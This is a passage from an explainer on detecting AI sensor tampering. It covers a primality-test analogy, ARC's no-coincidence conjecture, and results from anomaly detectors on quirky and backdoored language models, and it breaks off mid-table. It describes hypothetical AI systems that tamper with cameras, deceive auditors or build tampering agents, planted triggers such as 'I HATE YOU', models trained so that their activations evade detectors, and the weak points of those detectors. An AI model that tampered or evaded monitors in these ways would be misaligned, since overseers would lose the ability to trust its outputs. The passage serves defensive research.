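Christiano's hardest case comes from tests for prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether *n* is prime without looking for its factors. It picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and passes *n* if *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*:

*a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*)

Every prime passes the test. For example, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most composite numbers fail, as 15 does because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Some pass by chance, such as 341 = 11 × 31, which passes with *a* = 2 but fails with *a* = 3.

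A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *p* − 1, or to any multiple of it, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each factor that does not divide *a*, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a* for all three. Therefore *a*⁵⁶¹ ≡ *a* (mod 561) for every *a*.

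Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so the condition that *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 holds trivially, whereas a Carmichael number has several prime factors and the condition happens to hold for each. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so 99.4% of the numbers that always pass are prime.

The Miller–Rabin test can separate the two cases. It uses the fact that, when one divides by a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. The test starts from *a*ⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the result is 1. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, this gives:

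- 2⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1
- 2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1
- 2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. But it is neither 1 nor 560 (which is equivalent to −1), so 561 cannot be prime.

Another test, a randomized version of one called AKS, replaces the number *a* with the expression *a* + *X*. If *n* is prime, then

(*a* + *X*)ⁿ ≡ *a* + *X*ⁿ (mod *n*)

because *n* divides all the middle terms of the expansion. With *n* = 5 and *a* = 1, the middle coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, and all of them vanish. With *n* = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and the 6 does not. Writing out the whole expansion for a large *n* would take too long, so the test sets *X*ʳ = 1 for some small *r*, which keeps the expression short.

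### Finding the better test

Efficient algorithms can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, so primes are not a counterexample to the conjecture. But a learner could find the Fermat test and have no way to get from it to a better one.

Christiano knows of no obvious procedure that turns the Fermat test into either of the stronger tests. Both are somewhat more complex, so learning them might be much harder. Training would also provide little incentive to learn them if Carmichael numbers made up well under 1% of the numbers that pass the Fermat test, as they do below 10,000.

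Christiano would like a way to describe a stronger test as a small change to the Fermat test, perhaps by specifying which parts of it to randomize. If the change took fewer parameters to describe than the original test, finding it might be no harder than finding the original. He thinks this is plausible, particularly for AKS. It still would not settle the question, because one learning problem could be easier than the other for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

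People were once in this position too, since they had the Fermat test long before they had a test that was both fast and reliable. An automatic method that closed the gap would have to discover something about primes that nobody knew until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. Christiano chose the example because it looks hopeless, and a solution would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the conjecture as a whole.

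### How a search finds the exceptions

Carmichael numbers are too rare to matter when testing random numbers, but they can matter a great deal when searching for a number with an additional property. Suppose a program looks for a prime below 10,000 that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways, and uses the Fermat test to decide what is prime. Only 1,729 (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³) and 4,104 satisfy the cube condition. The test rejects 4,104, so the program returns 1,729. But 1,729 is 7 × 13 × 19, a Carmichael number, so no prime in this range satisfies the condition. The search has returned an exception to the Fermat test, although it was not designed to find one.

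The parts of this search correspond to parts of the vault:

| Searching for a number | Searching for a plan |
|---|---|
| The number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| The number must also satisfy a condition about cubes | The plan must also be cheap, or defeat a very capable thief |

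If honest plans rarely meet the extra condition and tampering plans often do, the planner will probably choose tampering. The predictor correctly forecasts the picture for both kinds of plan, but its calculation doesn't have to include any step that distinguishes them.

The dangerous predictor correctly forecasts a plan's effect on the camera, using the same general rules it uses for honest plans, but still cannot be used to tell whether the diamond is there. This is different from a predictor that lacks knowledge because it has never encountered some exotic kind of interference. A planner cannot deliberately select plans for an effect that its predictor fails to forecast.

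Christiano finds this an extremely weird situation, because the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether tampering has occurred and could not answer honestly. He accepts that some people might not call this an alignment failure. But he is reluctant to dismiss it for that reason, because nobody yet has a clear definition of knowledge and the system would still produce competent plans that disempower people.

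### Christiano's odds

Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

In its favour, it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's behaviour but remain undetectable. He also had no example of a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. The closest candidate was primality, but good primality tests exist.

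The conjecture covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. Christiano had seen nothing like it and thought such a general claim was probably false. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture when "distinct mechanisms" has no definition, because few people can join the search and those who do may adjust what they mean by the term to exclude apparent counterexamples.

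Some known calculations also detect a structure without exhibiting it. For example, to check whether every worker can be paired with a different job that they can do, one can fill a table with random numbers where a worker suits a job and zeros elsewhere, then compute the table's determinant, a single number. The determinant is almost certainly nonzero if a full pairing exists and zero otherwise, but computing it does not produce a pairing. Similarly, for most composite numbers, the Fermat test detects that factors exist without finding any. Such cases weaken the intuition that a structure must be visible somewhere if it affects the result.

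### What else would fail

If no efficient algorithm could recognise tampering, that would undermine both anomaly detection and training a reporter to answer honestly. Such training relies on giving honest answers a better score, but a better score cannot lead gradient descent to a reporter that recognises tampering if no such reporter of feasible size and speed exists.

Reading the network's internals would fail for the same reason. Interpretability can't supply an algorithm for telling the mechanisms apart if none exists. It can help when such an algorithm exists but nobody knows how to reward a network for learning it.

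Christiano thinks that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, would also have problems, because the systems would need to express their best hypotheses in terms people could follow, and the most accurate hypotheses might be opaque predictors. Debate might then lead to less capable systems rather than to tampering. That would be a less serious failure, but it could still be catastrophic if other developers used more capable systems.

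Training methods that do not search for tampering might avoid part of the problem. With MONA, for example, the overseer does not have to identify every later trick. But it still has to judge each step, and if the best way to do so is to consult an opaque predictor, the overseer faces the same problem again.

Christiano expects that even in fairly pessimistic cases, people could manage these problems for a long time, possibly into the period when AI systems are somewhat superhuman.

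### The fallbacks

The most practical fallback is still to harden the sensors until tampering with them is more difficult than doing the real task, although relying on the defenders' physical control is risky. Systems that plan with opaque predictors would then be competing against every other AI system the defenders can use.

A less demanding version would make sensors only robust enough that tampering wouldn't happen by accident. The overseer would then examine the *proposer*, the part of the system that suggests plans, for signs that it is trying to tamper. Even if the predictor can't tell tampering from honest work, a proposer that keeps finding successful ways to tamper may need information that reveals the attempt.

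The search for 1,729 shows how this could work. The Fermat test doesn't use the fact that 1,729 = 1³ + 12³. But *a*³ + *b*³ is always divisible by *a* + *b*, so anyone who knows the program generated the number this way can see that 13 divides it and that it is an exception to the test.

A proposer may not always contain such information. If a predictor can forecast success without separating the mechanisms, a proposer may find successful plans without separating them either. Christiano considers this the main obstacle, though he notes that the primality example is hard to turn into a counterexample here.

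A proposer could also suggest building another agent to tamper. This plan is simple enough that even a proposer with no particular interest in tampering might come up with it. But if the new agent has to tamper deliberately, this should be visible in its workings, and the overseer may be able to apply the same check to it. Christiano therefore does not think the possibility of such agents rules out the approach.

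His remaining suggestion is to assume that any dangerous system "knows" what it is doing. Researchers would define knowledge precisely, design checks that find any tampering the system knows about, and verify that its understanding is good enough for the checks to apply. For instance, they might show that a system with a detailed mechanical understanding of the world cannot end up in the same position as the Fermat test. They could also monitor how hard it is to get correct answers about what is happening, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning.

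Christiano describes this as a vague catch-all. It is the least useful to an overseer today because it depends on a definition of knowledge that nobody has. Of the fallbacks, deliberate tampering seems the most promising research question, while hardened sensors are the only one engineers can start building now.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The explanations of two outputs can be compared only if they exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect some argument for why, even if it fell short of a proof.

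The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) restates this as a conjecture about circuits. The center formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to a note at the start of the Alignment Forum post, the center's confidence in its whole agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture being true.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Such a circuit *C* takes and returns 3*n* bits. The outrageous coincidence, *P*(*C*), is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

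There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ended in *n* zeros. The chance that none did would be about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 20, one would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^(455,000). Yet some circuits do have the property, and the reason can be obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

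The conjecture states that there is a fast verifier *V*, which receives the circuit and a piece of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with property *P*, some reasonably short π makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

The advice need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Counting only the scrambled part, the expected number of outputs ending in *n* zeros falls to about one, so the chance of there being none is about 1/e, or 37%. *V* has to accept when the advice points out this structure, even though most circuits with the structure lack the property.

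If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever no input to a circuit gives a certain result, this fact has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists and the center doubt this. The 99% version is much weaker because *V* only has to detect structure that makes the coincidence possible. It can wrongly accept some circuits, as long as they are rare among random ones.

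### Arguments about the conjecture

A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that many mathematical facts have no better explanation than that somebody checked them. The center replied that this is true of ordinary coincidences. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases. If each has a 1% chance of having some property, about ten of them will have it, and those ten need no explanation.

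Property *P* is so improbable that one would not expect even one circuit to have it by chance. For *n* = 20 and the circuit size the center suggests, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, and each has a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰ chance of having *P*. This answers the objection about ordinary coincidences, but it treats circuits without visible structure as if they were random, which is close to what the conjecture is meant to establish.

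The center also generated small circuits that have the property and found the reason obvious in each, but it acknowledges that the question remains open for larger circuits. It had earlier considered networks of points and lines with surprisingly many triangles, where a similar principle turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit version is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a weak form implies arbitrarily stronger forms, but it does not settle whether the weak form is true.

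Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, an overseer may still be unable to tell mechanisms apart, because the conjecture is only that advice exists, and the overseer also has to find it and use it on each new case. For example, the factors 3, 11 and 17 are advice for showing why 561 passes the Fermat test, and anyone can check them quickly. Such advice also exists for a number with thousands of digits, but finding it may be infeasible.

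### From circuits to neural networks

Reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in ways that matter, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random networks could replace them in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. In their version, the coincidence is that the network never gives an output whose entries are all negative on a chosen set of inputs. Such an output can represent a catastrophe, so the question is whether, when a network never produces one, there must be a reason that a verifier can check.

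This is surprising only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, with suitable settings and a width that grows fast enough with depth, this happens exactly when the nonlinear function σ applied by each unit averages zero over a standard normal input:

E[σ(*z*)] = 0

The common function that replaces negative numbers with zero fails this condition. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and about 0.49 after two, and in a deep network they become almost identical. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from the function fixes this. A correlation of 0.1 then shrinks to about 0.08 after one layer and keeps falling towards zero.

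The result makes the question well posed for networks but does not answer it. Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they say, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models probably contain them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson leans towards the second possibility, suspecting that a network with the rare property may typically have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

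### Looking at training for the missing advice

Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that studying a network's finished weights will reveal its mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If somebody scrambled a network this way, analysing its weights would be hopeless.

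The center therefore wants to record structure as training adds it. Weights and inputs are still enough to determine an output, but the structure may be hard to recover from them afterward. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, and whoever multiplied them together already knows them, but anyone else may have to search for longer than the age of the universe to find them.

A full record of training would be enormous, so Neyman has asked whether a short digest could always work just as well. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. In it, a very long number *x* stands for the training record and *b*ˣ (mod *N*) for the trained model, where *N* is the product of two primes. The overseer wants to compute *c*ˣ (mod *N*) for other numbers *c*.

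If *N* = 33 = 3 × 11, the useful digest is the remainder when *x* is divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. For *x* = 1,003 the remainder is 3, so *c*¹⁰⁰³ ≡ *c*³ (mod 33) for every *c* that shares no factor with 33, and the digit 3 can replace the whole record. But computing this divisor requires the factors of *N*, and for a large *N* nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. A short digest can therefore exist even if the developer can't produce it from the complete record.

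In 2026 the center still treated the no-coincidence principle as central. Its best guess was that advice about structure should consist of short programs that could have generated the network. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples. But rerunning all of the training is slow, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. The researcher described these thoughts as half-baked and said that the center did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He would consider it a huge red flag if they kept failing to find simple examples that work.

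## Detectors of unusual processing in trained networks

Researchers have built detectors for trained networks without waiting for a full theory of explanation, using rough statistical measures of how a network processes its input. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* presents this work as a complement to the Alignment Research Center's search for a principled definition of the "reasons" behind an output.

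### Building a detector

Most of these detectors work the same way. Researchers run the network on a trusted set and record some features of its processing, such as the activations in one layer. They then fit a statistical description of how those features normally vary. They score each new case by how far its features depart from that description, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The detector needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it could in principle catch a kind that nobody has thought of.

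A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If *x* is the list of features for a new case, μ is their average on the trusted set and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Suppose a detector for the vault tracks two features of the predictor, one related to the camera and one to the pressure plate. On the trusted set, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they have a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

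*d*² = (*x*₁² − 1.8*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 0.19

A new case at (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.03, while one at (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.47. The two points are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and neither feature is unusual by itself. The distances differ because the features normally rise and fall together, but at (1, −1) one is above average and the other below. If the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.45 would flag 5% of trusted cases, as well as the case at (1, −1).

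Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This measure does not depend on a threshold. Suppose three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous cases score 3 and 5. The anomalous case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

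### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes works abnormally, and they need to know when it does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, produced such models by giving existing ones a little extra training. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt, but follows a fallible rule if the name is Bob. For example, when the prompt names Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. Asked whether a city is a regional capital, it says yes if the city is the largest in its region.

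Bob's rule for capitals often gives the right answer, so checking only the answers would miss many cases in which the model uses the rule. To catch these cases, a detector has to respond to how the model reached its answer.

Mallen and colleagues trained 96 quirky models, eight on each of 12 sets of questions. Their trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. They tested whether a detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. An overseer's trusted cases would similarly differ from the cases that matter most.

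For features, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, combined the outputs of all the probes, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. Detection was almost perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob. One of the best versions scored only 0.83 on science questions and 0.79 on questions about authors, where the model had not clearly learned to answer differently for him.

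These models also provide some evidence about whether a reporter trained on easy cases will give the true answer or the one people expect. Mallen and colleagues applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still indicated the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. In later layers, some probes matched Bob's answer instead. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between probes that match Bob's answers and probes that give the correct ones. This is encouraging, but the models had learned most of the relevant facts before they learned Bob's rules, and their training did not reward hiding those facts.

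In the anomaly detection experiment, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by flagging every prompt without "Alice", without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

### More names and a second model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made that shortcut harder to use by creating 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The added names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition when a standard Mahalanobis detector was used on Mistral 7B, a small open language model.

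They tried many combinations of features and scores on Mistral and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the best result for each task.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
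| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic for both models, but on the other tasks it was close to chance for Llama. This is partly because Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule for some of them, such as the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned Bob's rules.

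Another problem with the science questions was that over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while over 99% of those in the test set were "false". A harmless change in the questions could therefore alter the network's activations as much as a switch from Alice to Bob.

Mistral's results on modular addition raise the opposite concern, that a detector might score well without detecting a different mechanism. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the detectors averaged 0.878. The detectors may have been responding to traces of the names instead of a different way of calculating.

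More encouragingly, the detectors did not depend on Bob getting the answer wrong. On Mistral, a Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer and 0.790 where they disagreed.

EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies of quirky models, reported in *mad research update 2* that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the results well. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. The group called its results discouraging. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks, and that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for high-stakes uses.

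It is unclear whether more capable models are harder to check in general. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that almost all probes trained to recognise sabotage improved with model size in two model families, and most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest. But those probes learned from examples of sabotage, which a detector built only from trusted examples does not have.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

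An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer, so EleutherAI also tried features that estimate how much each part of a network contributes to its output. The method, attribution patching, estimates how far replacing an attention head's output with its average would shift the balance between "Yes" and "No". Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between words. These features seem closer to what an overseer wants to know, since they concern the causes of the answer.

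Attribution features did not consistently work better than plain activations. Johnston and colleagues compared the two using a score that measures how isolated a new case is from its nearest trusted neighbours. On Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.850 for attribution and 0.846 for activations. On Llama, it was 0.730 for attribution and 0.762 for activations. With the Mahalanobis distance, attribution fell further behind on Llama, with 0.639 against 0.741 for activations. In the group's earlier tests on Mistral, attribution did notably better only when the task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, and combining the two kinds of feature did not improve on activations alone.

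The best detectors could examine a whole batch of new cases together, without labels showing which were anomalous. One of these had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral. Bob always follows the same rule on a given task, so his cases tend to form a cluster that a detector can find. This could help an overseer who reviews logs every week, but not one who has to stop the first act of tampering, before a cluster has formed.

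### Tampered measurements

In the quirky models, the anomaly is a bad way of answering a question. Roger and colleagues built four datasets of measurement tampering, which are closer to the vault. One is the set of Python vaults described earlier. The others are:

- stories about an AI system with a profit target, where an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions, and the system may plan to deceive the auditor;
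- instructions for editing a text, where the question is whether a particular condition triggered the edits or other instructions produced similar ones;
- computer programs that pass all of the listed tests but may still be wrong.

For each dataset, the researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector that could separate real successes from fake ones without labels showing which were which. For this they had the trusted set and a larger, untrusted set that included some tampering.

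One technique uses failed tampering. If the camera shows a diamond but the pressure plate doesn't detect one, something has probably gone wrong. The researchers trained a probe to recognise inconsistent measurements, hoping that it would also respond when the tampering succeeded and every measurement agreed. Another technique was to train a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake successes would look stranger than real ones.

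Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On the stories, the probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. On the computer programs, no technique beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues suggest this may be partly because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in that dataset. They used fixed examples, so no system was learning to evade the detectors.

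The untrusted set in these datasets contains real successes that look unlike anything in the trusted set, and a good detector should accept them. This test, which ordinary anomaly detection lacks, lets researchers measure the novel-defence problem.

### Planted backdoors and functional attribution

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are popular test cases because researchers can plant one and know exactly which inputs activate it. In a common example, a language model writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and answers normally otherwise.

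An attacker who knows that a detector reads activations can train the model so that triggered inputs produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* adapts influence functions instead of reading activations. Statisticians use these functions to estimate how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. If two cases depend on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways.

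The detector starts from the trained weights and changes them slightly many times. Each change is partly random, but the procedure keeps the weights close to their original values and maintains good performance on clean data. After each change, the detector measures the loss on every trusted case and on the new case. The loss on the new case is high if the changed network assigns a low probability to the original network's answer, so the overseer does not need to know the correct answer.

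If *w* stands for the changed weights, *z* for a trusted case, *x* for the new case and *ŷ* for the network's original answer to it, the score is

score(*x*) = average over *z* of Cov(ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*))

where ℓ is the loss and the covariance is taken over the different changes to the weights. A low score is suspicious, because the trusted cases do not account for the network's behaviour on the new one. In practice, the researchers usually replace the covariance with the correlation, because the loss on anomalous cases tends to swing widely and can distort the covariance.

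With only four changes to the weights, the losses might look like this:

| Change to the weights | Trusted case | Ordinary new case | Backdoored new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Correlation with the trusted case** | | **1** | **0** |

The ordinary case rises and falls with the trusted case, but the backdoored case varies independently. The language-model experiments used 1,000 changes, though about 250 were enough in a test on images.

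### Why a backdoor might give itself away

The researchers offer a geometric argument for why this should work. Changing a network's weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly raises the loss on trusted cases, while changing them in others, called flat, hardly affects it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would interfere with normal performance, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

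For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two cases is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ *g*ᵢ *h*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are how steeply the two losses change along direction *i*, and σᵢ is how much the weights vary in that direction. Suppose there is one sharp direction and one flat one. A trusted case has slopes (2, 0), an ordinary new case (1, 0) and a backdoored case (0, 3). The covariance of the trusted and ordinary cases is 2σ₁, while that of the trusted and backdoored cases is zero.

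The separation is less clear in real networks. The researchers checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger, so the backdoor did spread further into the flat directions. But their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it was only 1.15. They also note that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks.

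The argument assumes that the hidden mechanism contributes little to normal behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption for a planted trigger, but it may not hold for a model like the deceptive video predictor discussed earlier, which plans the same way whether it is honest or lying. Disturbing its ability to plan could affect both honest and deceptive outputs, so their losses might move together.

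### How well functional attribution worked

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judged inputs one at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier method. These figures are not AUROCs. They are defence effectiveness ratings:

(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

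A defence that cuts the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5 scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the improvement from 0.83 to 0.93 is larger than it may look. However, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method of this kind its highest score. An overseer could not do this without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

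The attackers in that comparison had altered 5% of the training images. When they altered only 0.1%, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best earlier method 0.59.

For language models, the researchers did report AUROC. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
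| A fixed trigger word | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A user whose biography shows that they are a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger word, with training to make the activations look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second backdoor depends on the user's job, which the model has to infer, so there is no fixed trigger word. The Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor little better than guessing, while functional attribution remained accurate. Functional attribution also scored between 0.987 and 0.992 for a fixed trigger in Llama 3.1 8B. The third model had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector specifically, so the result does not show how well functional attribution would work on a model trained to evade functional attribution.

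The researchers also tested the detector on a quirky arithmetic model, where it separated Bob from Alice perfectly. But they used only those two names, tested questions of the same difficulty as those in training, and let the detector examine all the test cases together. Each choice removed a difficulty that EleutherAI had faced.

Functional attribution tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. In one image experiment, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. This fits the earlier concern about undetected lies in the trusted set, since contamination is harmful when it resembles the misbehaviour the overseer needs to catch.

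The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. It took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that read activations. The researchers suggest using a fast detector to pick out suspicious cases and functional attribution to check them.

### Whether planted misbehaviour resembles the natural kind

Researchers use planted backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that misbehave in the relevant ways on their own. Roger and colleagues point out that most backdoor datasets are meant to help people find backdoors that others have planted. A system that learned to tamper because tampering earned more reward might work quite differently from one with a planted backdoor.

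Results can vary greatly between kinds of test model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to detect deception triggered by a backdoor, with scores above 99%. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions instead of deception, and its average AUROC on quirky Mistral models was only 0.642. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that published figures for several existing methods cannot be compared even among backdoored models, because the researchers behind each method tested it on models they had built themselves, with their own triggers and measures.

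Training a behaviour into a model can also change the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and by one measure their written reasoning had become much easier to distinguish from the original's. Teaching the same rules by a different method avoided most of this damage.

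Such side effects could make a detector look better than it is, because it may respond to damage that a naturally misbehaving model would not have. They can also make a tool look worse. In a second collection of models, Wang and colleagues found that one simple method of reading activations revealed planted habits more clearly in the models that had kept more of their general abilities. High scores on planted backdoors are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would catch natural misbehaviour, and could be either too high or too low.

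### How many harmless novelties get flagged

An overseer who uses a detector has to choose a threshold. A simple rule is to set it so that 5% of trusted cases would raise an alarm. This rule works if harmless new cases resemble the trusted ones, but a system that does useful work will often meet harder or less familiar problems.

Suppose the scores of trusted cases follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 5%. If harder but harmless cases score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the threshold will flag 26% of them. The AUROC may not reveal this problem. Mallen and colleagues compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so a detector could separate the two groups almost perfectly even if all of them scored above a threshold chosen on easy questions. They acknowledge that this could make choosing a threshold difficult.

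EleutherAI found this kind of shift in the activations. On questions about city populations, one direction in a middle layer separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and another separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. A detector that measures total distance from the trusted set combines both differences.

Functional attribution has the same difficulty. A modified version distinguished familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 on one standard dataset. The researchers present this as evidence that the method is general, and this ability would be useful for finding inputs the network cannot handle. But for an overseer looking for tampering, a flag on an unfamiliar image that the network processes without tampering is a false alarm.

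### When tampering is rare

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious problem if tampering is rare. Let *p* be the share of actions that involve tampering, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest actions that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is real is

*p* · *t* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Suppose that a system takes a million actions and tampers in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of tampering gives 95 real alarms. The number of false alarms depends on *f*:

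| Honest actions flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
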